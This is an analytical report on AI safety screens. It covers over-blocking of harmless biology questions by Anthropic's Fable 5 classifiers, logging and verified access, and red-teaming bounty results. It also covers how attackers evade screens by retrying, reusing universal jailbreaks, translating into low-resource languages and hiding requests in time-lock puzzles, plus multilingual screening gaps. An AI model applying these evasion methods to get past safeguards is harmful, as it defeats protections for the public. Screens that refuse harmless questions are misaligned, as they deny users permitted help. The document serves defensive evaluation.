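Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, but quickly narrowed the screens. Users complained that harmless questions set off the safeguards, and some had sessions stop mid-task. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the over-blocking as a running joke.

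Anthropic's defence was that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and, by the company's own assessments, could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Building a more precise screen first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules, and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Cunningham and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in January, using synthetic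 examples to teach a classifier the exact boundary between allowed and restricted content.

The update mainly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. If the original screen did block nearly every biology request, an 85% cut would still leave roughly one in seven going to the weaker model.

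In August, Anthropic described the 85% improvement as applying to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September it described the same improvement as applying to how often the safeguards fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Depending on which description is accurate, researchers may have benefited less than the figure suggests.

Anthropic also reported 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity screens with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed the model to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic still redirected requests for penetration testing, exploit development and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

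In early tests in November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were about cybersecurity.

Two successive 60% cuts would leave 16% of the original cyber blocks, and the two biology cuts would leave 9%. These are rough estimates, because some of the figures count false alarms, others count all blocks, and the mix of products differs. The number of remaining blocks also can't be worked out from percentage cuts alone.

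A fall in blocks does not prove that a screen has become more accurate. The rules may have changed, as with flaws in source code, or the screen may be missing more harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. An independent evaluator could check this by running both screens on the same requests and having experts judge those on which the screens disagree. This would separate requests that the old screen wrongly flagged from those that the new screen wrongly lets through.

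### Logging, appeals and verified access

An operator can also answer a flagged request normally and log it for later review. This avoids interrupting harmless users, but it cannot prevent harm from a single dangerous answer. It seems better suited to subjects where one answer does little damage and a pattern of requests reveals more than a single request.

Review takes a lot of work because so many flags are wrong. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 5,095 flags in the opening example would need about 425 hours to find 95 harmful requests. An automated reviewer could handle most of the flags, but someone would then need to check for its mistakes.

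Logging also reduces privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including business traffic it might not otherwise have kept. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data and said it would use the data mainly to detect complex attacks and find false alarms. After customers objected, it announced a system that would keep the data in storage controlled by the customer, who would also do any human review by default. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

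Letting users appeal could help when a screen has misunderstood a request, and successful appeals would provide realistic examples for training. Anthropic already invites comments on its cyber safeguards by email, but improving a later classifier doesn't help someone with an urgent task. A faster appeal could go to a stronger model or a human reviewer. Either would still have to decide whether to believe the user's explanation, and attackers could use appeals to learn which explanations work.

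Verified access deals with this more directly by using information from outside the conversation. Suppose one in 100 people who ask for a certain exploit is malicious, but only one in 100,000 among vetted professionals. If answering a malicious request does 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the operator should refuse unknown users who ask for it and answer vetted ones.

Anthropic does this with Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions. At first, access went mainly to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By September 2026, a Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity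 or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through two expanded programmes.

Verification can wrongly exclude students, independent researchers and small companies that have good reasons for their work but few formal credentials. It can also wrongly admit a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account. paddo mentions a commenter who reported being in the cyber programme and still finding Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. Another commenter said that the programme relaxed safeguards for whole organisations instead of individual users. These are only anecdotes, but the second would be a weakness if true, because vetting an organisation reveals little about each person who works there.

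Another option is to restrict what people can do with the model instead of who can use it. Anthropic's Claude Security, which uses Mythos, scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining the cyber programme. They receive the more capable model's findings but cannot prompt the model freely, which makes it harder to use the same abilities for an attack.

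## Does a screen hold against attackers who adapt to it?

Skilled attackers have found ways past every screen they have tested at length, but the better screens make this slow and difficult. Participants in Anthropic's red-teaming found one serious vulnerability in its production system in about 198,000 attempts. Whether that is good enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how many people can use a technique once someone finds it.

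### Known attacks and new ones

Researchers often measure a screen's miss rate on a fixed collection of attacks. These attacks worked on some earlier system, and developers can train their screens on similar examples. Adaptive attackers switch to different techniques, so the most important attacks are not yet in any collection.

Anthropic reported that its 2025 screens reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, the usual measure, from 86% to 4.4%. But a participant in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful questions in a subject area.

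Kramár and colleagues used requests for help with cyberattacks to compare known attacks directly with new ones that a language model wrote for the study. An attack counted as a success only if the target's answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training, so harmless rewordings should not have inflated the results.

| Screen | Known jailbreaks missed | New attacks missed |
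|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 70% | 48% |
| Google's selected probe | 2.4% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.7% | 21% |

The better probe design nearly eliminated misses on known jailbreaks but barely helped with new attacks. An operator choosing a screen by its record on known jailbreaks would prefer the selected probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the probe missed twice as many new attacks. Flash may have missed fewer partly because it is stricter, since it also flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 7% for the probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

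This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that probes are difficult to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its answers. But Google's probe read one layer while the model processed the request, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer and keeps reading as the model answers.

### How retrying turns a small miss rate into a likely success

Suppose a screen has a fixed chance p of missing each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

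P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Miss rate of 0.1% | Miss rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A screen that catches 99.9% of attempts will probably fail against someone who can make 1,000 of them. Cutting the miss rate tenfold forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts, which is a serious obstacle for a person typing by hand but much less of one for a program.

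Repeating an attack can be as effective as adapting it. Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model up to ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the screen and obtained a harmful answer. They used the formula above to estimate how the model would have done by repeating its first turn. Across 100 requests, repetition did better. When they showed the model successes and failures from other runs, adaptation had only a negligible advantage. But this probably reflects how poorly the model learned from its failures, and skilled people may learn much more from theirs.

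An attacker gains nothing by resending an identical request to a screen that always gives the same verdict on the same text. Kramár and colleagues warn against cascades that decide at random which messages to escalate, because an attacker could keep resending a request until a random choice let it through. Resending can still work against exchange classifiers, because the target's answer can change between attempts.

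### Closing accounts after repeated flags

An operator can limit an attacker's attempts by closing accounts. If the system closes an account after five flags, the attacker has to succeed within the first five attempts. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%.

To make 1,000 attempts, the attacker would now need 200 accounts. If a message costs one cent and an account costs $20, the total cost rises from $10 to about $4,000. The cost rises much less if the attacker can get free or stolen accounts, so closing accounts works best when the operator can also recognise accounts that belong to the same person.

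False alarms do more harm when they can close an account. Suppose an operator closes any account that gets five flags in 100 messages. A user with a false alarm rate of 0.05% has about a one in 400 million chance of reaching five by false alarms alone. For a chemist with a rate of 5%, the chance is 56%. Five flags are therefore strong evidence against the first user but almost none against the chemist. The operator could compare users with others in the same line of work, or count only flags that a stronger model or a human reviewer has confirmed.

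Even so, counting flags across messages can reveal attacks that a single verdict misses. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack beat deployed classifiers but triggered many flags during its search. They recommend monitoring batches of interactions as well as individual ones.

Closure mainly penalises attackers while they search for a jailbreak. An attacker who already has a working technique may trigger no flags. Others might do most of their searching on another system, such as an open model with a similar screen, and try only the most promising results on the real target.

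### Why one success can lead to many

The retry formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, but an attacker who finds a disguise that works on one question can usually try it on others.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past a screen on any one question and tries eight questions. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of succeeding on at least six is about one in 2.5 million. But if the same disguise works on either every question or none, the chance of succeeding on all eight is 5%. A screen that fails in the second way is far more dangerous, even though its average miss rate is the same.

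Differences between requests can also make retrying less effective than the average suggests. If every request has a 20% chance of getting through, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 89% of the time. If half the requests have a 40% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 20%, but ten tries will succeed on only about half of the requests. A single average miss rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Knowing how successes cluster by technique and by question would be more useful.

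Reuse also spreads the cost of discovery. If a technique takes 100 hours to find at $50 an hour, it costs $5,000, or $10 each if 500 people share it before the developer blocks it. Those people also don't need the skill to find it themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

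An attack technique may also work on several companies' systems. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told the agency that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits the same weakness in another system.

### Anthropic's red-teaming

Anthropic designed its red-teaming to look for reusable techniques. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants access to a protected Claude model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tried to find a single approach that would produce detailed answers to all eight. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

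Language models graded the answers to each question against a list of important details, which they had drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on at least six of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
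|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

The production system's rate is nearly four times lower than the old system's, but the counts are too small to show clearly that it is better. Participants found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in those two systems combined, and the production system received 22% of the attempts. If the systems were equally hard to beat, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of being in the production system. The probability of finding no more than one there would be:

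0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

So a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time even if the new system were no better than the old one. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before treating a difference as established. If the production system had received 695,000 attempts and yielded vulnerabilities at the rate observed, participants would have found three or four. Four against 13 would have given a probability of about 2.5%, which is fairly convincing.

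The evidence that exchange classifiers help is somewhat better. All three newer systems use them, and participants found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three. The same calculation gives a probability of about 4.5% when comparing these three systems with the old one. Grouping them after seeing the results makes this evidence look a little stronger than it is.

Even these calculations are generous, because they treat every attempt as independent. One participant might send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the number of distinct ideas matters more than the number of messages. Cunningham and colleagues also counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their messages refused. This excludes people using the free access for something else, but it could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the screen.

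The test conditions also changed. The old screens protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the later two systems, Anthropic replaced half the questions, offered larger rewards for more universal attacks, and gave participants practice questions with their grading criteria. These changes should have helped or motivated attackers, which makes the later results more impressive. But participants no longer had to spend credits on each message, so they may have made more careless attempts, lowering the number of vulnerabilities per attempt.

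### How long the attacks took

The time participants needed does not show a steady improvement in the defences. On the old system, they found four techniques that passed on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. On the single exchange classifier, they found one such technique, after 100 hours. In the bounty for the two-classifier cascade, nobody passed on all eight questions, and the high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find.

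The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that the fastest discovery in each of the other three systems took less time. But this comparison favours the production system, because the fastest of 13 discoveries in one system will usually be quicker than the only discovery in another, even if both systems are equally difficult. The hours are also participants' own estimates.

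Successful attackers' times leave out the hours spent by everyone who failed. Anthropic estimated from its logs that participants spent 1,736 hours in total on the production system, and they found one high-risk vulnerability in that time. An average based on a single success is very uncertain, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 300 to almost 70,000 hours per vulnerability. Publishing the total hours for every system would allow a fairer comparison than the times of successful attempts alone.

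The same figures suggest how much account closure might add. Participants made about 114 attempts an hour. Each counted participant had more than 5% of messages refused, so together they received at least 9,900 refusals. A rule that closed accounts after five flags would have closed up to 1,980 accounts. The test measured the screen without this deterrent, so an attacker on the public service might find the same search much harder.

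But the bounty results may also understate what the best attackers can do. None of the 569,000 attempts produced a technique that passed on all eight questions for the cascade. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The smaller test of the production system also found no universal jailbreak, but that is even weaker evidence of robustness.

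### Can a cheap filter guard a more powerful model?

A theorem from 2025 gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a cheap text filter can ever be completely reliable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, considered a filter that reads requests before they reach a language model. They made four main assumptions:

- The filter does much less computation than the model.
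- It cannot see the model's weights or activations, although its developers can question the model while training it.
- Harmless requests vary widely, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a long time to solve.

The best-known time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, chooses a starting number r, and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do t squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help. The creator can use the primes to take a shortcut.

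A tiny example shows how this works. Take the primes 7 and 11, so that n = 77, and let r = 2 and t = 10. Without the primes, the solver squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The creator knows that the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, can be replaced by its remainder when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more steps.

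Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to hide harmful requests inside text that looks like a harmless request. They prove that, for any suitable source of harmless requests, some language model can recover and obey the hidden requests, while any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish them from harmless ones. The filter does not have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot detect the hidden request. The attacker needs little more computation than it takes to write a harmless request.

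*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, keeps this result and another about filters that check answers. The second result is that an answer filter can fail even if it does more computation than the model, but it applies only when harm is very hard to recognise from the text, such as when a complicated business plan has discriminatory effects that nobody would notice at first. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an answer filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

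### What the theorem means in practice

The theorem shows that filtering fails for some models, but these may not include any that people use. Ball and colleagues (2025) had to construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside, and they conceded that its behaviour might be "contrived".

They defend the result by arguing that an outside regulator might not know how a particular model behaves internally, so it would need a filter that works for every model. They also point out that seemingly artificial weaknesses have caused real losses. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. These are good reasons to take the theorem seriously, but a company protecting its own model only needs a screen that works for that model.

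A version of this problem could arise in practice, because a small screen may be unable to decode a disguised request that its target can decode. But unlike the theorem's hidden requests, real disguises usually look odd, so a screen can sometimes flag them without understanding them.

The theorem may also require a larger gap in computation than exists between many real screens and the models they protect. The proof usually allows the model t steps and the filter t^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model could perform a trillion steps, the result would cover filters that could perform about a million. Ball and colleagues note that real filters are often much smaller than the models they protect, but a classifier a quarter of the model's size is not obviously weak enough for the theorem to apply.

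The theorem does not cover probes, because they read the target's activations. If the target has to recover a hidden request before following it, a probe could in principle detect the request at that point. The theorem therefore supports Anthropic's and Google's decision to monitor activations, although it does not show that any particular probe will work.

The proof does not establish Ball and colleagues' further conclusion that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. A filter that stops most attackers using little compute can be very useful, even if a perfect one would need a lot of compute or be impossible. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often real attackers would succeed.

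### Making attacks expensive

Vassilev, at NIST, published a different impossibility result in 2026. His proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical systems, shows that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. It doesn't give attackers a way to find a prompt that works, so Vassilev thinks defenders should aim to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This requires continual red-teaming and repair. Anthropic similarly describes full robustness as "probably impossible" and aims to make successful jailbreaks require substantial resources.

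The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found ways past every system it examined. But Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A determined attacker can still spend several hours on a jailbreak, so delay alone is not much protection.

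An attack can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two disguises that could fool the old screens. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first disguise and about half with the second. An attacker may therefore get past the screen and still receive unreliable instructions. But the large difference between the disguises suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

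How well higher costs deter attackers depends on what they want. A criminal who hopes to make $1,000 has little reason to spend $5,000 on a jailbreak, especially if a weaker model without a strong screen will do. Someone trying to build a weapon may not care about the money, but may lack the technical skill to beat a good screen. If the people who most need a model's help are also the least able to jailbreak it, an imperfect screen can still prevent much of the harm.

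That protection weakens when skilled attackers sell access or publish their methods, and it may also weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Kramár and colleagues used an automated system to improve the instructions for their attacking model, which raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Future attacks may therefore take less human time than red-teamers need today. Well-funded groups are even harder to deter, because they can pay for thousands of hours of searching and keep any technique they find secret.

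## Does screening work equally well in every language?

The first claim that self-screening works across languages rested on one harmful request in Spanish. In their 2024 vision paper, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, Wu and colleagues gave the request to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and checked by hand that both recognised it as harmful. Spanish was an easy test because models learn from huge amounts of Spanish text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) describe a 2023 experiment in which unsafe English prompts were translated into languages with little training data. Translation raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, while the rates for widely used languages were much lower. One of SelfDefend's tuned screens later missed most harmful prompts in Bengali.

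Screens have improved since then, but they still tend to do worse outside English. The gap is usually small in German or Spanish and large in Tamil or Swahili. In one test on hate speech, current screens did little better than guessing on Arabic and on Hindi typed in Latin letters.

The target model's own refusals follow a more complicated pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues gave 61 configurations of commercial models 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. Of these configurations, 22 gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language. xAI's Grok models answered 22% of the prompts in English but only 12% in Bengali, and failure to understand the Bengali explained little of the difference. So switching language doesn't always help an attacker. But in languages with little training data, models more often refused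 a prompt on one try and answered it on another, which helps an attacker who keeps retrying.

### Why a screen gets worse outside English

The most obvious cause is a shortage of training examples. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Chinese and English made up almost half of its 1.19 million examples, and 13 languages made up 94%. That leaves about 67,000 examples for all the others. For most languages, the screen must depend on the earlier training of its underlying model, Qwen3.

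How well a screen works in different languages can depend heavily on its underlying model. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that, like many screens, choose between fixed options and give a probability for each. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy compared with English, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6.

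Screens also split text in some languages into smaller pieces. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in Tamil or Amharic may take several. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English for the same message, checking that message takes about three times the computation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a screen for 46 languages with a maximum input of 1,200 tokens, which would hold only a third as much text in such a language. Anthropic's probe, which averages its scores over 16 tokens, would cover about four words of that language at a time instead of twelve in English, so a single odd word could trigger a flag more easily.

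Training labels often come from English too. For PolyGuard, a screen for 17 languages, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) labelled English examples, translated them by machine and gave each translation the label of its original. They asked people to check 50 examples per language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the majority labels for originals and translations agreed at 0.94, so translation seldom changed the verdict. But the annotators agreed with one another at only 0.46, which leaves doubt about the labels themselves, and any wrong English label was copied into the other 16 languages.

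Much informal Hindi online is written in Latin letters, but HaloGuard's developers told their translation model to write Hindi only in Devanagari script. So the screen may have been trained on very little Hindi in the form many people type. Mixing languages within a prompt makes detection harder. PolyGuard's F1 score was 89 on a set of mixed-language prompts, compared with 94 on the English versions.

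Some harms depend on local rules and beliefs, which translation can't supply. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derived safety rules from 17 regulatory documents and used language models to write test requests directly in each language. Qwen3Guard's largest version caught 44% of the plain violations and 4% of those reworded as professional enquiries. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which received the relevant rule with each request, caught 94% and 72%, though it also flagged 27% of the harmless plain requests. Qwen3Guard may therefore have missed many violations because its definition of harm differs from *BabelSafe*'s. These percentages are averages across languages, including English, so they don't measure how performance differs between languages.

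Local context probably matters less for a narrow screen. A request for nerve agent instructions is dangerous in any country, but a health rumour or an ethnic insult may make sense only to people who know the place.

### Results on translated tests

Most multilingual tests are translated from English. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate theirs, which has 29,000 items, or about 1,700 per language. On this test, PolyGuard scored an F1 of 87 on harmful requests, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3. But the comparison favours PolyGuard, because its training data came mostly from machine translations of the same English collection as the test.

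PolyGuard did much worse on some text from other sources. It caught 98% of the unsafe examples in ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, but only 65% of toxic texts in Ukrainian and 46% of toxic Thai tweets. Thai is one of the 17 languages PolyGuard was trained on. Language may not explain the whole drop, because tweets differ from chatbot requests and the people who labelled them may have used different standards.

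Translation itself can make a test too easy. Du and colleagues gave the same questions to their 25 models in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. The models did better on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons:

| Test | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| Logical inference | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

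A researcher who used only the language model's translations would have found less than half of the real loss. Du and colleagues suggest that such translations are easier for models because they stay close to the English. The same underestimate could easily occur with harmful requests, although neither test is about safety.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their youth protects them from the health risks. Language models turned the questions into safety rules and conversations that followed or broke them, and Google Translate translated these into African languages. The test has 2,307 items in ten languages.

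The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored an F1 of 97 when the rules and conversations were in English, 85 when only the conversations were in an African language, and 78 when the rules were too. The larger model scored 95, 81 and 52 in the same three conditions. Keeping the operator's rules in English seems better for these two reasoning screens, though some of the other screens did better with translated rules. Qwen3Guard scored 64 in English and 30 to 42 in the African languages. With both rules and conversations translated, the selected models misjudged 24% of Swahili items and 44% of Nyanja items, compared with about half for random guessing. The Nyanja test had only 39 items, so any one model's error rate could easily be off by 15 points.

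F1 also doesn't show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), whose authors developed a competing screen, compares screens on 72,229 items in English, Chinese and four other European languages. Their four-billion-parameter screen scored within a point of Qwen3Guard on detecting harm, but flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. Three competing screens flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

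### Results on text from native speakers

RTP-LX is a set of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted to their own languages. Qwen3Guard labels messages safe, controversial or unsafe, and its strict setting treats controversial messages as harmful. On RTP-LX, the largest version with the strict setting scored an F1 of 92 in English, 88 in Arabic, 75 in Indonesian and an average of 84 across 30 less prominent languages. With the looser setting, which lets controversial messages through, the English score fell to 75 and the average for the 30 languages fell to 44, apparently because the model labelled many toxic prompts in those languages controversial instead of unsafe. An operator who loosened the setting after checking only English would lose far more protection in other languages than the English results suggested.

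Sabadin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison by language, using HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose test cases native speakers wrote or checked. Each language had about 140 harmful cases, which expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. There were also at least 418 harmless cases per language that resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it.

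| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, false alarms | Qwen3Guard 8B, misses | PolyGuard, false alarms | PolyGuard, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Dutch | 25% | 10% | 59% | 2% |
| Italian | 26% | 11% | 59% | 1% |
| French | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Portuguese | 26% | 12% | 64% | 4% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
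| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both screens had their lowest false alarm rate in Hindi, but they also missed much of the harm in that language. A report that gave only false alarms would therefore make Hindi speakers look the best served. PolyGuard had its most false alarms in Arabic, and more misses there than in any language except Hindi.

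Using a larger model did not fix the weak screening in Arabic and Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a screen scored a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. In nine of the languages, the average rose from 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% for the largest. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. Native speakers distinguished the cases with a balanced accuracy of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

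These false alarm rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the harmless cases were deliberately difficult. Small differences between languages mean little, since the harmful cases in each language came from only about 20 templates, but the gap for Arabic and Hindi is too large to be explained by chance. The screens were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. All three authors are connected with a company that sells harm detection, so they have an interest in showing that current methods fall short.

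### One threshold for every language

A screen that understands a second language fairly well can still make many more mistakes in that language if its threshold was set using English. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both languages. The operator sets the threshold so that the screen flags 0.05% of harmless English texts and catches 95% of harmful ones. In the second language, harmless texts score half a standard deviation higher and harmful texts half a standard deviation lower.

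| | English | Second language, English threshold | Second language, its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 0.05% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Harmful texts caught | 95% | 87% | 74% |

With the English threshold, speakers of the second language get five times as many false alarms, and the screen misses 13% of harmful texts instead of 5%. If one request in ten is in that language, the overall false alarm rate is only 0.07%, so the problem would be hard to spot from the average.

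A separate threshold brings false alarms back to 0.05%, but the screen then catches only 74% of harmful texts, because harmful and harmless scores overlap more than in English and changing the threshold cannot fix that. If both groups had only scored half a standard deviation higher, a new threshold would have restored the English results exactly.

Both kinds of problem occur in practice. An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. If the script adds about the same amount to every score, a higher threshold for Chinese would help. A higher threshold would do little for Arabic in the hate speech test, because harmful and harmless cases got nearly the same scores.

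Du and colleagues set each model's threshold so that 95% of the answers it accepted in English were correct. With the same threshold, only 90.0% of accepted answers were correct in Tamil and 90.6% in Swahili. Accuracy outside English fell by 3.5 points on average, but the models' confidence fell by only 1.8 points, so they were often wrong without appearing uncertain.

### Translate, retrain or recalibrate?

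The main remedies differ in when the operator has to pay for them:

| Remedy | Cost of preparation | Cost per message | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into English, then screen | Low | A full translation | The time to translate |
| Train the screen in many languages | High | None | None |
| Use a probe on the target's activations | Moderate, if English examples are enough | Almost none | Almost none |
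| Set a threshold for each language | Moderate | Language detection | Almost none |

Translating text into English lets an operator keep using a good English screen, and it could help most with screens trained mostly on English data. Kumar and colleagues tested one such screen, MD Judge, on a safety test in English and in translation, and its F1 score fell from 83 to 43. PolyGuard's fell from 88 to 83. If translating back into English lost nothing, it would recover about 40 points for MD Judge and five for PolyGuard. These gains are upper limits; none of these studies measures how well screening works after translation.

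Real translation would lose some of the original. When HaloGuard's developers translated training data out of English, the models they used turned slang into polite, formal prose, refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a typical language, and sometimes translated their own instructions instead of the text. A live system could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but a translation that softens the request is harder to notice. An attacker could try to cause such errors, or pick a language that the translator handles badly.

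The delay from translation depends on the length of the text. HaloGuard's translations had a median of 51 tokens, which would take about one second to write at 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a 20,000-token document would take almost seven minutes, although the system could translate sections in parallel. Translation can also delay streamed answers. Japanese, for example, puts the verb and any "not" at the end of a sentence, so the screen may have to wait for the whole sentence.

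An operator could limit translation to languages its screen handles badly. If those languages make up 2% of traffic, and translating and screening a message costs half as much as answering it, the average cost per message rises by only 1%. But only speakers of those languages would wait longer for answers.

**Multilingual training** has the best evidence. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a screen trained for Indian languages that averaged an F1 of 88 on user messages across 11 languages, compared with 89 in English. In 81 training runs, Du and colleagues found that skills learned in English carried over to other languages, and that a few thousand examples in the target language reduced large losses. Gains were small beyond about 2,000 examples, and no amount of training they tried closed the gap completely.

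The mix of examples matters too. HaloGuard's bias against Chinese script arose because the developers at first translated only harmful examples. They fixed it by translating each harmful request together with a similar harmless one. But when translated harmless examples grew to about two-thirds of the data, the screen caught fewer harmful requests in English.

The translations are also hard to check automatically. In a trial with Amharic, the automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful requests that manual review found accurate. The developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which kept the good translations but removed one safeguard against bad ones.

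Shared representations could reduce the need for translated examples. If a model represents "bomb" in similar ways in English and Swahili, a probe trained on English might recognise the word in both. *CREST* (2025) applies this idea to a separate text classifier. It groups 100 languages into clusters and trains the classifier on one or two widely used languages from each, 13 in all. This requires far fewer translated examples than training on all 100, but it assumes that languages in a cluster are similar in the ways that matter for safety.

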